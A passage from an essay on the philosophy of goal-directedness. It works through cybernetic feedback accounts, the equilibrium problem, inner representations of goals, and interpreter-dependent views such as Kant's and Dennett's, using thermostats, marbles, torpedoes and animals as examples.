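| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | 12, 32, 2, 47 |

When k is 0.5, the room warms up smoothly. When k is 1.5, the heater overshoots, but each miss is half as large as the one before, so the room still settles at 20 degrees. When k is 2.5, each miss is one and a half times as large as the one before, and three steps take the room to 47 degrees. The error shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2. When k is exactly 2, the room swings between 12 and 28 degrees forever.

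Even when k is 2.5, the heater warms a cold room and cools a hot one. It fails because it overcorrects and takes no new reading until each correction is over.

Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine with a similar fault. It chases a moving light and swings further past it each time it turns back. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious movement problem at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. According to Wiener, whom Nahas quotes, the comparison started with the machines. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot in this way, and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, a well-known result of injury to the cerebellum. Rosenblueth and colleagues tentatively suggested that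 the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

This is fairly good evidence that voluntary movement relies on feedback, since Wiener had worked out the form of the disorder from machines. But it isn't evidence that having a purpose *consists* in feedback, because the patient still wants the drink even though he has lost control of his hand. The runaway heater is harder to judge. It never settles at 20 degrees, so its goal can't be whatever state it ends up in. An observer could still work out that 20 was the target, because every correction is in that direction and the heater would do nothing at exactly 20.

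The heater example also shows why none of this requires a cause that comes after its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people believed it involved such causes. When the heater warms the room from 12 to 16 degrees, the cause is the error it has just measured. If someone cuts the power a moment later, the room never reaches 20, but that error still caused the first step. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes this as present causes having present effects, with causation running in a circle.

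The essay makes the odder claim that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality". Nahas finds this needlessly radical. He thinks it most likely means that we see purposes when we view a system from outside and causes when we view it from inside. Explaining the heater doesn't require this division, since one can describe both what causes each step and where the steps lead.

### Taylor's stopped clock

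The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised nearly every definition in the essay. He noted that if behaviour is any change with respect to surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever things move around it. The essay defines a goal using the word "correlation", which it never explains, and in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in any mutual relation.

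Nahas reports two odd consequences that Taylor drew. If someone puts a weight in a roulette wheel so that it stops at one number, the wheel acquires a purpose. If a clock breaks down at midnight on the first of January, it too had a purpose, because its hands reached a final condition that coincides with another event, the start of the year.

Requiring feedback seems to exclude both cases, since no signal from midnight steered the clock. But the essay defines negative feedback as control by the margin of error between an object and its *goal*, so we must know the goal before we can identify the feedback. In a footnote, Taylor redefined feedback without mentioning goals, as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This avoids the circularity but is too broad. It covers a fire in a sealed room, which uses up the oxygen and dies down, though nobody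 supposes that the fire's goal was to go out.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, remarking that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. As Nahas reports, they widened the class of purposeful things to include passive objects, such as the loaded roulette wheel and a compass needle. This was consistent, but it weakened the contrast they had drawn between torpedoes and ordinary machines, and it raises the question of whether a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also has a purpose. They also insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", whatever the structure of the thing that acts.

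Their best argument was about a car that follows a man down a road to run him over. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes them asking what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls is guiding it. The man has the same reason to jump out of the way in either case. If we were right to call the pursuit purposeful before we could see whether anyone was driving, finding the seat empty doesn't change the behaviour we observed.

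But it might change what we should conclude, because behaviour can mislead us about purposes. A driver who only wants to scare the man, and plans to brake at the last moment, follows him as closely as a driver who wants to kill him. In his rejoinder, Taylor pointed out that people don't have to observe their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. The driver knows about his plan to brake before he does anything that shows it. That suggests his purpose is a state he is in rather than a pattern in his behaviour.

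Rosenblueth and Wiener had also criticised Taylor for not explaining what he thought purpose was. He now proposed that, roughly, someone acts purposefully if he desires a result and acts as he does because he believes that doing so will bring it about. Taylor said that Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926) had suggested this analysis. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair, and he used "desire" just as broadly. So the heater's lack of conscious thoughts about the temperature didn't give him enough reason to deny that its setting is a desire.

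### Perry's thermostat

Taylor also noted in his rejoinder that the idea was more than thirty years old. Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), had already asked whether a thermostat or the governor of a steam engine acts with a purpose. Wiener may have got the idea from him, since he attended Perry's seminars at Harvard and later corresponded with him, but Nahas considers the evidence of influence limited.

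Perry was interested in systems that cancel disturbances, so that the environment's action and the system's response add up to a constant result, which he wrote as E + R = C. A candle flame that regains its shape after a gust of wind doesn't qualify, because it does nothing to counteract the gust and just burns as before once the air is still. A furnace with a thermostat qualifies because it gives out more heat while the cold is still coming in. Perry thought it made no difference that people design thermostats. He even said it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature good and an open window bad, whereas James had held that nothing in mere matter could make one state better than another.

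Taylor wrote that Perry had reviewed a thesis "virtually identical" to that of Rosenblueth and Wiener. Perry did not adopt the thesis himself. He was willing to let people call the furnace purposive, but he preferred a stricter use of the term. The furnace responds because of the cold. It is a law of the furnace that its responses keep the house at one temperature, but that result is not *why* it responds. To say that it burns in order to warm the house, one would have to show that it burns because burning warms the house, and would not burn otherwise.

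Suppose the heater is wired backward, with k = −0.5, so that it cools a room that is already too cold. The errors are now 8, 12, 18 and 27. The heater will keep making the room colder for as long as it has power, because the results of its responses don't change how it responds. An animal that got colder every time it moved would presumably try something else. In 1918 Perry found real purpose in this kind of learning. As Nahas describes his view, a general propensity keeps the animal trying and determines what counts as success, while particular acts become means because they suit the end.

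A machine can meet this condition in a small way. Suppose the backward heater reverses the sign of k whenever the error has grown. The errors are then 8, 12, 6 and 3, and the heater switches to warming the room because cooling it increased the error. Perry called behaviour automatic if one can deduce the response to a stimulus from a rule, so he might have replied that the heater is just following a longer rule. But if following a rule excluded purpose, no animal whose learning follows rules would have purposes either.

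### Goals that do not exist, and too many that do

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two more difficulties for the cyberneticians' definition. The goal may not exist, and there may be too many candidates for it. The definition requires a correlation with another object or event, but someone can search a drawer for a pin that isn't there. In that case there is nothing to be correlated with and no signal from the goal to guide the search.

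Perry had discussed this case in 1918. Nahas reports that Perry compared the search to a lock, and finding the pin to a key that would fit the lock if the key existed. This seems right, but it means the goal depends on the searcher's state, which determines what would count as finding a pin. It is not clear that anyone could describe that state from inputs and outputs alone.

The other difficulty arises even when the search succeeds. When a torpedo hits a ship, it also reaches a definite correlation with the ship's boiler, the ship's cook and the patch of sea under the keel. Experiments can rule out some of these as its goal. If the cook goes ashore, for example, the torpedo still follows the ship. But the ship is hard to separate from the noise of its propellers. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off German acoustic torpedoes. When a torpedo went for the noisemaker,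 the German navy would have said that it missed, but going by its behaviour alone, one could equally say that it reached its goal. The goal could also be described as balancing the signals from the torpedo's left and right sensors, a state that a technician could produce on land with no sound at all.

### What a stored target settles

Many control systems avoid some of these problems by storing a target. The book *The Things We Do* gives the example of cruise control. The driver presses a button at, say, 65 miles an hour, and that speed becomes the system's goal. The system compares the car's speed with the stored value and uses the difference to adjust the throttle.

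A stored target value accounts for one kind of missing goal, a state the machine doesn't reach. If a hill is too steep for the engine, the car may never get back to 65, but 65 is still the target because the controller stores that value. Searching for a missing object takes more than a number. A missile searching for a particular bridge needs something like a picture to compare with its camera image, and with that picture it can search a valley even if the bridge is gone.

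Requiring a stored target also excludes the broken clock, which makes no comparisons. But storing a target and comparing it with the present state is not enough. An alarm clock stores seven o'clock and compares it with the current time, but does nothing to make seven o'clock come sooner. To pursue its target, a system must also use the comparison to bring the present state closer to the target.

A stored target rules out some candidate goals, but it may leave more than one. Cruise control doesn't aim at a particular fuel consumption, since it lets consumption change on every hill. But if its sensor measures how fast a wheel turns and someone fits larger tyres, the car may do 68 when the controller registers 65. The controller has missed its goal if the stored value stands for the speed of the car but reached it if the value stands for the speed of the wheel, and the circuit works the same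 way in either case.

Finding a stored target also requires looking inside the machine, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had ruled out. Even then, it may not be obvious what counts as a stored target. In the toilet tank, the water level at which the valve closes depends on where the float sits on the link connecting it to the valve. If that position is a stored target, so is almost any part whose shape determines where a process stops.

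Storing a target does not answer Perry, because the backward heater stores one too and drives the room's temperature away from it. Storing a target also does not make it the machine's own, since the driver chose the target speed of 65. Hans Jonas later objected that cybernetics confuses carrying out a purpose with serving one.

Taylor could add that the controller doesn't want to go at 65. But he allowed for desires that people have without noticing, and the stored value functions partly like a desire, since together with the present speed it determines what the controller does next. The driver's desire to get to a meeting on time affects much more of what he does. It can make him take another road or skip lunch, and he may slow down if he hears that the meeting is off. The controller will hold the car at 65 until someone changes the setting or turns it off.

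## What separates seeking a goal from settling into equilibrium?

A heater that corrects half its error at each step takes the error from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1. A cup of tea at 28 degrees in a 20-degree room cools to 24, 22 and 21 when measured at intervals just long enough for it to lose half its extra warmth. Its distance from room temperature shrinks through the same values as the heater's error, by the same equation.

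The tea and the heater also respond in the same way to a steady disturbance. If the room loses one degree at each step, it settles two degrees below the heater's target. If a candle under the cup adds one degree at each step, the tea settles two degrees above room temperature.

Few people would say that a cup of tea cooling to 20 degrees is trying to reach that temperature. A marble in a bowl doesn't seem to be trying to get to the bottom either, although it rolls there from any side and rolls back if someone flicks it. Systems that return to one state in this way are equilibrium systems. Some of them, such as the system that keeps a mammal's temperature steady, do seem to have goals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau used the name "equilibrium problem" for the task of excluding the others from the class of goal-directed systems.

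### Plasticity, persistence and independence

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purpose by feedback in 1943. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) later tried to describe more exactly what goal-directed systems do. As the philosopher Matthew Tugby explains in *Teleology*, their accounts rest on two features. A system is plastic if it can reach the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state. An experimenter can test for both without knowing what is inside the system, for example by moving the target or blocking the way.

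Nagel formalized the idea. A system in some state G has parts whose condition affects whether it stays there. Some changes in one part would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" toward G if, over some range of such changes, the other parts also change, so that it stays in G or heads back to it. The wider the range, the more directively organized the system is.

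His main example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. Drinking a pint of water would by itself raise the concentration, but the kidneys and muscles change their rates and bring it back down. If you sweat, they change their rates in the other direction.

But the marble also passes these tests, since it reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a flick. Nagel therefore adopted a further requirement from Sommerhoff, that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. At any moment, the value of one must leave the others free to take any value within certain limits.

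He illustrated this with the Watt governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, and when it runs too fast they swing outward and partly close the steam valve. If someone unhooks the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread, because no law of nature connects the two. For the marble, by contrast, the laws of motion determine how strongly it tends back toward the bottom from any given height up the side.

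### Bedau's pendulums

Bedau noted that Nagel had not made clear which variables must be independent. He tested several readings, along with some later revisions, by looking for a pendulum or marble that satisfied each one.

The simplest reading requires only that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, but it admits one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, or from a balloon, where the pull of gravity on the bob changes slightly with altitude. Varying a pendulum's length or height does not give it a goal. Most real pendulums would also qualify, since things like air resistance affect them independently of gravity.

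But temperature and altitude don't bring a pendulum's bob back. Only gravity does that, whereas both the kidneys and the muscles restore the blood's balance. Yet requiring a goal-directed system to have two independent restoring forces doesn't rule out every pendulum. Bedau's counterexample is a steel bob with a magnet underneath it, which has no goal even though gravity and magnetism both pull it back.

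A further requirement that the restoring forces work together would exclude gravity and the magnet, but it would also exclude Nagel's own best example, the kidneys and muscles. Each responds to the water in the blood and not to the other.

One could instead require the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. A pendulum doesn't meet this requirement, because gravity pulls the bob back harder the farther a gust pushes it. But a healthy body also matches its response to the disturbance, as when the kidneys remove more water because you drank more.

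Nagel replied to this criticism by requiring disturbing and restoring forces to be independent except for any balance that the system itself brings about. The spread of the governor's arms, for example, depends on the engine's speed only because someone has connected them. Bedau's counterexample was a shattered bowl. A marble lying among the pieces does not roll back when someone flicks it, so the intact bowl's construction also brought about the balance.

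Robert Van Gulick proposed the last repair, which required that the causal link between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. In response, Bedau imagined a steel bob hanging from a rubber band in a gravity-free chamber, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the chamber's temperature. Bedau argued that one could keep complicating a pendulum like this forever without giving it a goal.

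This example is weaker than the others. The traffic changes the length of the band and the waterfall powers the magnet, but neither responds to where the bob is. When the bob swings aside, the magnet pulls it back directly. To make that link less direct, Bedau would have needed something like a camera that tracks the bob and a motor that pushes it back. Many people would then say the apparatus does aim to keep the bob still. He claimed in a note that definitions based on internal structure, such as negative feedback, lead to the same conclusions as definitions based on behaviour. His pendulums don't establish this, because none of them has a part that measures how far the bob has moved.

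Feedback without measurement is not enough to make a system goal-seeking. When fusion in the Sun's core speeds up, the core heats up and expands, which cools it and slows the fusion. The Sun also supplies its own energy, like a heater and unlike a cup of tea. Yet it seems no more plausible that the Sun is trying to keep its core at fifteen million degrees than that the tea is trying to cool.

### Good for something

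Bedau concluded that making an equilibrium system more complex, however much, does not give it a goal. He thought the difference was value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and an engine's governor is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not be good for anyone.

To test this, Bedau added a benefit without changing the marble's motion. He imagined an animal that balances using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, and people who use a marble in a bowl to find out whether a surface is stable. The marble moves as it did before, but now it is *for* something. Bedau argued that the difference isn't just the complexity that the animal or person adds, since a solar system full of moons, rings and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system without anything in it having a goal.

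This shows that value can affect *function*, which is what a part is for. But the goal of staying upright belongs to the animal, not the marble. Bedau said only that the marble becomes part of a goal-directed system, and that value is necessary but not sufficient for a goal. Value is still not sufficient when combined with the earlier tests. If I leave my tea to cool until I can drink it, its cooling is plastic, persistent and good for me, but cooling is not the tea's goal.

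Having a goal probably does not require value either. Suppose that the owners of a house die in a distant hospital and their heater keeps the empty rooms at 20 degrees for another month. This benefits nobody, but it would be strange if the heater lost its goal the moment they died. Bedau's note allows for such cases by requiring only that an appropriate person believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. But then the owners' intention, rather than any actual value, explains why the heater has a goal, and an intention is already directed to an end.

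The meaning of "good for" raises a similar worry. Bedau held that something can be good only for a thing with interests of its own, which do not depend on what anyone else wants from it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, although both need a steady supply of it to last. Bedau said that only the plant can be better or worse off, and that explaining why would take a theory of value.

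Bedau's account explains ends by what is good, so it would be circular if a plant's good consisted in reaching its natural end. Bedau replied that one can choose a different theory of value, that the details may work out so that no circle arises, or that the circle may be harmless because two ideas can clarify each other even if each appears in the other's definition. The third reply is fair, but such a circle cannot settle a disputed case, because anyone who doubts that the plant has an end can equally doubt that it has interests. James did not think that matter alone could make it good for anything to survive, so he would have asked for the missing theory of value before granting that the plant has interests. Bedau links goals to value but assumes an answer to the question of what can have a good of its own.

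### Goals in very small amounts

Nagel did not want to count the marble as goal-directed because then nearly every process would have a goal, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, accepts that the marble has a goal, though only barely. He draws on Nagel's concession that before Newton a swinging pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed. Babcock asks us to imagine that someone discovers a law that predicts almost perfectly how bacteria swim toward food. Bacteria would then look more like falling rocks, but they would behave as before. He concludes that the law would make them less mysterious but no less goal-directed.

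A physicist's understanding of a pendulum can't take away a goal it had, which is a good reason not to distinguish goal-seeking from settling into equilibrium by whether the laws of physics explain the behavior. But this doesn't show that the pendulum has a goal. If people before Newton thought it had one, they may have been wrong.

Babcock relies on a theory that the biologist Daniel McShea proposed in 2012. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) attribute plasticity and persistence to a large physical field that surrounds and guides a smaller thing. The sound of a ship spreads through the water around a homing torpedo, so the torpedo can start anywhere within the sound, or drift off course, and still find its direction. A mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, but a watch that receives signals from a phone corrects itself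 because the signals reach it wherever its wearer goes. On this theory, gravity guides the marble in the same way, and hurricanes also have goals.

The theory needs a measure of how goal-directed a thing is. Babcock's rule of thumb is how far it can depart from its path and still return. A falling rock can hardly depart from its path, the marble can a little, and the torpedo much more. McShea and Babcock instead count levels of nesting and the separate systems that work side by side. The marble is one solid thing in one field, while a dung beetle has many layers of structure for steering alone, and other systems for avoiding obstacles, following smells and growing. These measures can disagree. Measured by distance, a boulder in a mile-wide crater is more goal-directed than a bacterium looking for food, because it can stray farther and still return, but the bacterium has more levels.

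Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree answers Nagel's worry. The word "hot" is useful even though everything has a temperature. Degrees help less with another of Bedau's objections, that we would attribute the wrong goal to a faulty system. A heater wired backward makes a cold room as cold as it can and keeps it that way, so by the tests of plasticity and persistence it is seeking a freezing room, though its owner would say it is broken.

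The field also doesn't determine what the goal is. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles won't steal it, and it holds its course by the Milky Way. But it could use the same band of light to roll the ball in the opposite direction. The field helps to explain how the beetle holds its course, but something in the beetle has to determine which course that is.

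### What is the cat waiting for?

One reason to look inside a system is that it may never reach its goal. Scheffler also described a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. Its behaviour fits waiting for a mouse, but it also fits other goals. A defender of the systems view can say that the cat would chase a mouse if one came out, and that this makes catching a mouse its goal. Scheffler replied that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it wasn't waiting for cream.

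Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, adds a case in which the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment the mouse came out. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. He also discusses a bird of prey that always wounds its victims but hardly ever kills them. What the bird would do suggests that it aims to wound, but its goal may be to kill. One can say instead that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing got in the way, but nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance, and if an obstacle is just whatever stops the cat, the statement is trivially true.

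Philosophers had run into the same difficulties when they tried to define fragility by what a glass would do if someone struck it. Some concluded that fragility is a basic power of the glass, and that this power explains how the glass would behave when struck. Tugby suggests that being directed to a goal may also be a real property that explains a system's behaviour, rather than merely consisting in that behaviour. This view fits the cat, but doesn't by itself settle whether the marble has such a property.

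The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that an evolved program, written mainly in an organism's DNA, encodes the goal before the process starts. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is also programmed but has no goal, and that observers judge what an animal's goal is without seeing any program. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, rejects the objection about observers, because how we find out that a process has a goal is a separate question from what gives it one. But he doubts that such a program exists, since what genes do often depends on their surroundings.

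Okasha's preferred candidate for what distinguishes goal-seeking is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. In the simplest case, the system compares this state with the actual situation and acts to change the situation. The representation need not be conscious. Such a state would explain how a salmon can be heading for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. It would also explain why human actions count as goal-directed although people are not especially persistent. People get distracted, change their minds and give up, but they have some result in view while they are acting.

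The definition must also require that the system act to bring about what it represents. A woodpecker that sees a hawk has an inner state that represents the hawk and helps cause the woodpecker to flee, but the hawk isn't its goal. A physical system can meet this requirement, as cruise control does when it adjusts a car's speed to match the stored speed.

It is harder to say which systems qualify. Okasha is unsure whether the idea covers a tadpole turning into a frog, since something in the tadpole's genes would have to represent the frog. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple systems could literally have representations. The requirement may even exclude the regulation of water in the blood, the example Nagel used to explain what a goal-directed system is. As Bedau describes it, the water concentration directly controls how fast the kidneys and muscles work. In that case nothing needs to represent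 90%, which may just be the level at which the water going in equals the water going out. Okasha accepts the risk of excluding such examples. If no inner feature unites the usual examples, he thinks we should conclude that they don't form a natural kind, and perhaps that people project goals onto them.

### Acting on a false sign

A marble that comes to rest in a dent halfway down a bowl hasn't made a mistake. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues hold in *Biological Mistakes* that organisms make mistakes but atoms and inorganic molecules do not. If a molecule does something unexpected, the physicist was mistaken about how it would behave.

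In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) use this idea to describe goal-directed activity, which involves action that has to meet a standard, such as happening when the organism needs it and not at other times. They argue that organisms start and stop these actions in response to *markers*, which are signs of the relevant conditions. For example, blood has to clot at a wound. A short sequence of amino acids, rather than the wound itself, activates the platelets, the cell fragments that begin the clot, because the sequence is a reliable marker of injury.

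An organism can make mistakes because a marker may be present without the injury it marks, or because another organism may exploit it by imitating a marker it responds to. Some markers are genetically determined, and animals acquire others by learning that two things go together. Hill and colleagues also discuss birds building nests and learning to sing, which they must practise and correct against a standard before the result is useful.

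Calling a clot in an uninjured vessel a mistake assumes that clotting is for sealing wounds, or that the animal ought to stay alive, and that is what was in dispute. As a definition of goals, the account would be as circular as Bedau's. But Hill and colleagues offer it as a starting point for studying mechanisms, and for that purpose biologists can agree that clots belong at wounds without agreeing on why.

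### Marble, thermostat, missile, woodpecker

The table applies the four responses to the same cases. Hill and colleagues present their account as one of biological systems, so the entries for the two machines extend it.

| Requirement | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Homing missile | Woodpecker hunting grubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (Bedau) | Fails, unless it benefits someone | Passes, since it benefits the occupants | Passes, if its users think hitting the target is good | Passes |
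| Guidance by a field, in degrees (McShea and Babcock) | Passes, barely | Passes, probably to a low degree | Passes to a higher degree | Passes to a very high degree |
| Inner representation of the goal (Okasha) | Fails | Passes only if its setting counts as a representation | Passes if it stores a description of its target | Passes, if it has its food in mind |
| Liability to mistakes (Hill and colleagues) | Fails | Passes only if its maker's standard counts | Passes only if its maker's standard counts | Passes, since it may drill where there are no grubs |

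The machines are the hard cases, but markers suggest a physical difference between a thermostat and a cup of tea. If you hold a lit match near the thermostat's sensor, the heating turns off even if the room is freezing, because the furnace responds to the sensor and not to the room. A heat-seeking missile may chase a flare for the same reason. The tea cools because it is warmer than the air around it, and this involves no separate temperature reading that could be wrong. The marble, the Sun and all of Bedau's pendulums also change without a separate reading of their state.

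This distinction does not depend on what is good for anything, and it seems to separate goal-seeking from settling into equilibrium better than complexity does. But it doesn't identify a system's goal. The thermostat beside the match has made a mistake only if its goal was to warm the room and not just its sensor. The same problem arises with cruise control on larger tyres.

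## Do goals exist only for an interpreter?

The owner of the thermostat beside the match could say that the thermostat made a mistake, while a technician could say that it responded correctly to its sensor. If nothing in the circuit determines which description is correct, perhaps the thermostat has no goal of its own, only the goals that the two people attribute to it. A goal is interpreter-dependent if a system has it only relative to someone who describes or predicts the system.

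Philosophers have connected goals with observers in different ways. Immanuel Kant thought that we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, although we can't know whether they do. Projectivists hold that people who attribute goals to a tadpole or an engine are reporting their own reaction to it. Daniel Dennett, who focused on prediction in *Intentional Systems* (1971), came to hold that a system has goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent.

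### The tree and the watch

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant called an organism a natural purpose, which he provisionally defined as a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. His example was a tree. It produces other trees of the same kind, and it produces itself by turning the material it absorbs into wood and leaves. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree makes its leaves, but it dies if it keeps losing them.

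Kant then made the definition more exact. The parts of a natural purpose must be possible only in relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. A watch meets only the first condition. Nobody would make a balance wheel except for a watch, but one wheel moves the next without producing it, and a watchmaker outside the watch makes them all. A watch can't replace a lost wheel, repair itself or make other watches.

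Kant thought that we have to think of a tree as if a plan had guided it, but that this doesn't show the tree really has a purpose. In his view, human beings understand a whole by working out what its parts do. We can make sense of a whole that determines its own parts only by imagining a plan, as the plan of a house determines where the builder puts the walls. A mind that grasped the whole and the parts together might never need the idea of a purpose. Kant therefore treated that idea as a rule for research. A botanist should ask what each part of a plant is for, while explaining as much as possible mechanically, but she can't learn from the rule what the plant is in itself.

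Kant said it was absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention had arranged. Darwin's theory weakens this claim, because selection can fit parts to a whole without a plan of the whole. Biologists still ask what organs are for, so Kant's rule has lasted better than his reason for thinking it unavoidable. He also took it for granted that people have purposes and can act from an idea of a result, and he compared the tree to this familiar case.

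### Goals as projections

Projectivists explain psychologically why we class so many different things as goal-directed. As Okasha describes the view, a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's growth into a frog may have nothing in common except their effect on us. Both look as if something were consciously aiming at a result, or as if someone had designed the process to produce one. Okasha gives three reasons for taking this view seriously.

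One reason Okasha gives is that biologists in general rarely use the term "goal-directed", whereas they use "function" constantly. This is weak evidence, as he admits, because people can attribute goals without using the word. His next reason is that the examples are so varied: knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its home stream. But the wings of birds, bats and insects also differ in structure and evolved separately, and nobody thinks that we project wings onto these animals. Wings do share something that an engineer can measure, however, and it is still unclear whether goals do.

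His remaining reason is that people seem biased, from early childhood, toward seeing intentions where there are none. The best-known demonstration is a film of two triangles and a disc.

### The bullying triangle

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes using a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc cut out of cardboard. They placed the shapes on a lit glass plate and moved them slightly between exposures. The only other thing on screen was a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. Each of three groups of undergraduate women saw the film twice.

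| Viewers | Film | Instructions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Forward | Write down what happened | 33 described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds; 19 told a connected story |
| 36 | Forward | Treat the shapes as people and answer ten questions | 35 described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive" or "bully"; 33 said the disc entered the house for safety; 18 said that two men were fighting over a woman |
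| 44 | Backward | Treat the shapes as people and answer four questions | 42 managed to do so, but their stories varied much more |

Only the responses of the 34 viewers given open instructions are evidence of what people do spontaneously, because the experimenters told everyone else to see the shapes as people. Only one of the 34 described the film in geometric terms, writing about a solid triangle entering a rectangle, and even she called the triangle "he" by the end.

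Details of the motion determined what the viewers saw. When the large triangle moved up to the small one and stopped, and the small one then moved off in the same direction, the large one seemed to hit it. In the backward film, the small one seemed to hit the large one. Viewers always saw the shapes push or pull the door and never saw the door push them. Heider and Simmel thought this was because the door never moved by itself.

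The film is good evidence that people see goals readily, and that simple features of movement affect which goals they see. People found stories in the film even when it was played backward, including one involving Man, Woman, Evil and Fate.

But the film alone can't establish that the shapes have no goals. We know they have none because we know somebody pushed pieces of cardboard around. The same viewers would have seen a chase in a film of a dog running after a rabbit, and they would have been right. Heider and Simmel said they were not trying to find out whether their viewers' answers were correct. If people tend to see goals too often, we should check our attributions more carefully, but it doesn't follow that all of them are wrong.

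Okasha gives an example of such a check. Portia spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it, and seem to plan the route in advance. Experiments showed that the spider just follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. This is a reason to stop saying that the spider plans its route, but not obviously a reason to deny that it is pursuing its prey.

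### Predicting by goals

Heider and Simmel wrote that the large triangle in their own film "chases" the others, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. Dennett built a theory of mind on this kind of simplification.

Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess computer. You could try to predict its next move from the state of its circuits, which he called the physical stance. You could also work through its program, assuming the machine runs as designed, which he called the design stance. He thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for either method to be practical, even for their designers. But you could still take what he called the intentional stance and ask what the best move would be for a player who wanted to win and knew the positions of the pieces.

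People use the intentional stance on animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict that it will go for the cheese without knowing anything about its brain. The method starts from what the animal ought to want and believe. Dennett inferred an unfamiliar creature's wants from what it needs to survive and reproduce, since natural selection would have shaped it to meet those needs. This is a reasonable way to predict behaviour, but it doesn't answer James, who denied that selection makes survival an end. It only gives us reason to expect that the creature will often behave as if survival were one.

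The intentional stance also works on some very simple things. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) said that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. He also described an electrician who, when explaining how to protect a water pump from lightning, said that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking another.

Dennett's claim changed considerably between 1971 and 1981. In 1971 he said that his definition of intentional systems didn't imply that they *really* have beliefs and desires. In an early passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he called some computers intentional systems whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires. By 1981 he held that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest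 sense.

On this view, everything might have goals. One could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replied that we gain nothing from this prediction, since we already knew that lecterns stay put. The same reply applies to the marble in the bowl and the cooling cup of tea.

But what we gain depends on what we already know. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict the closing value of the stock market from the movements of particles. They never need to treat anyone as wanting anything. If goals depend on whether a predictor needs them, then people have no goals for these Martians. Dennett answered that the Martians would predict every finger movement correctly but miss that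 other movements would have had the same result. A broker who wants to buy shares could dial with a different finger or word the order differently, and the sale would still go through.

Jonathan Bennett proposes a similar idea as a condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. We may speak of what a thing thinks and wants only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A mouse might run to the cheese, climb to it or gnaw through a box, and these movements belong together because each gets it closer to the cheese. Whenever a simple thermostat acts, the same strip of metal bends and breaks the same circuit, so its actions already share a physical explanation and attributing a goal to it would not unify them further. The condition is attractive, but it needs a way of deciding when two episodes have the same physical explanation, since the mouse uses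 one brain for everything it does.

Dennett conceded that the simple thermostat's belief is hardly about temperature. Its control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices. He imagined giving the thermostat more ways to sense conditions in the room, such as an eye that could detect people shivering. The more connections it has, the fewer other jobs its internal organisation would suit.

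These extra connections would help us decide which goal to attribute to the thermostat beside the match. Suppose the improved thermostat detects people shivering and keeps the boiler on even though its sensor is hot. The hypothesis that it is trying to warm the room now predicts its behaviour better than the hypothesis that it is trying to warm the sensor. Nothing the ordinary thermostat can do would distinguish the two hypotheses, and Dennett could say that in its case there is no further fact to discover.

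### Are the patterns real?

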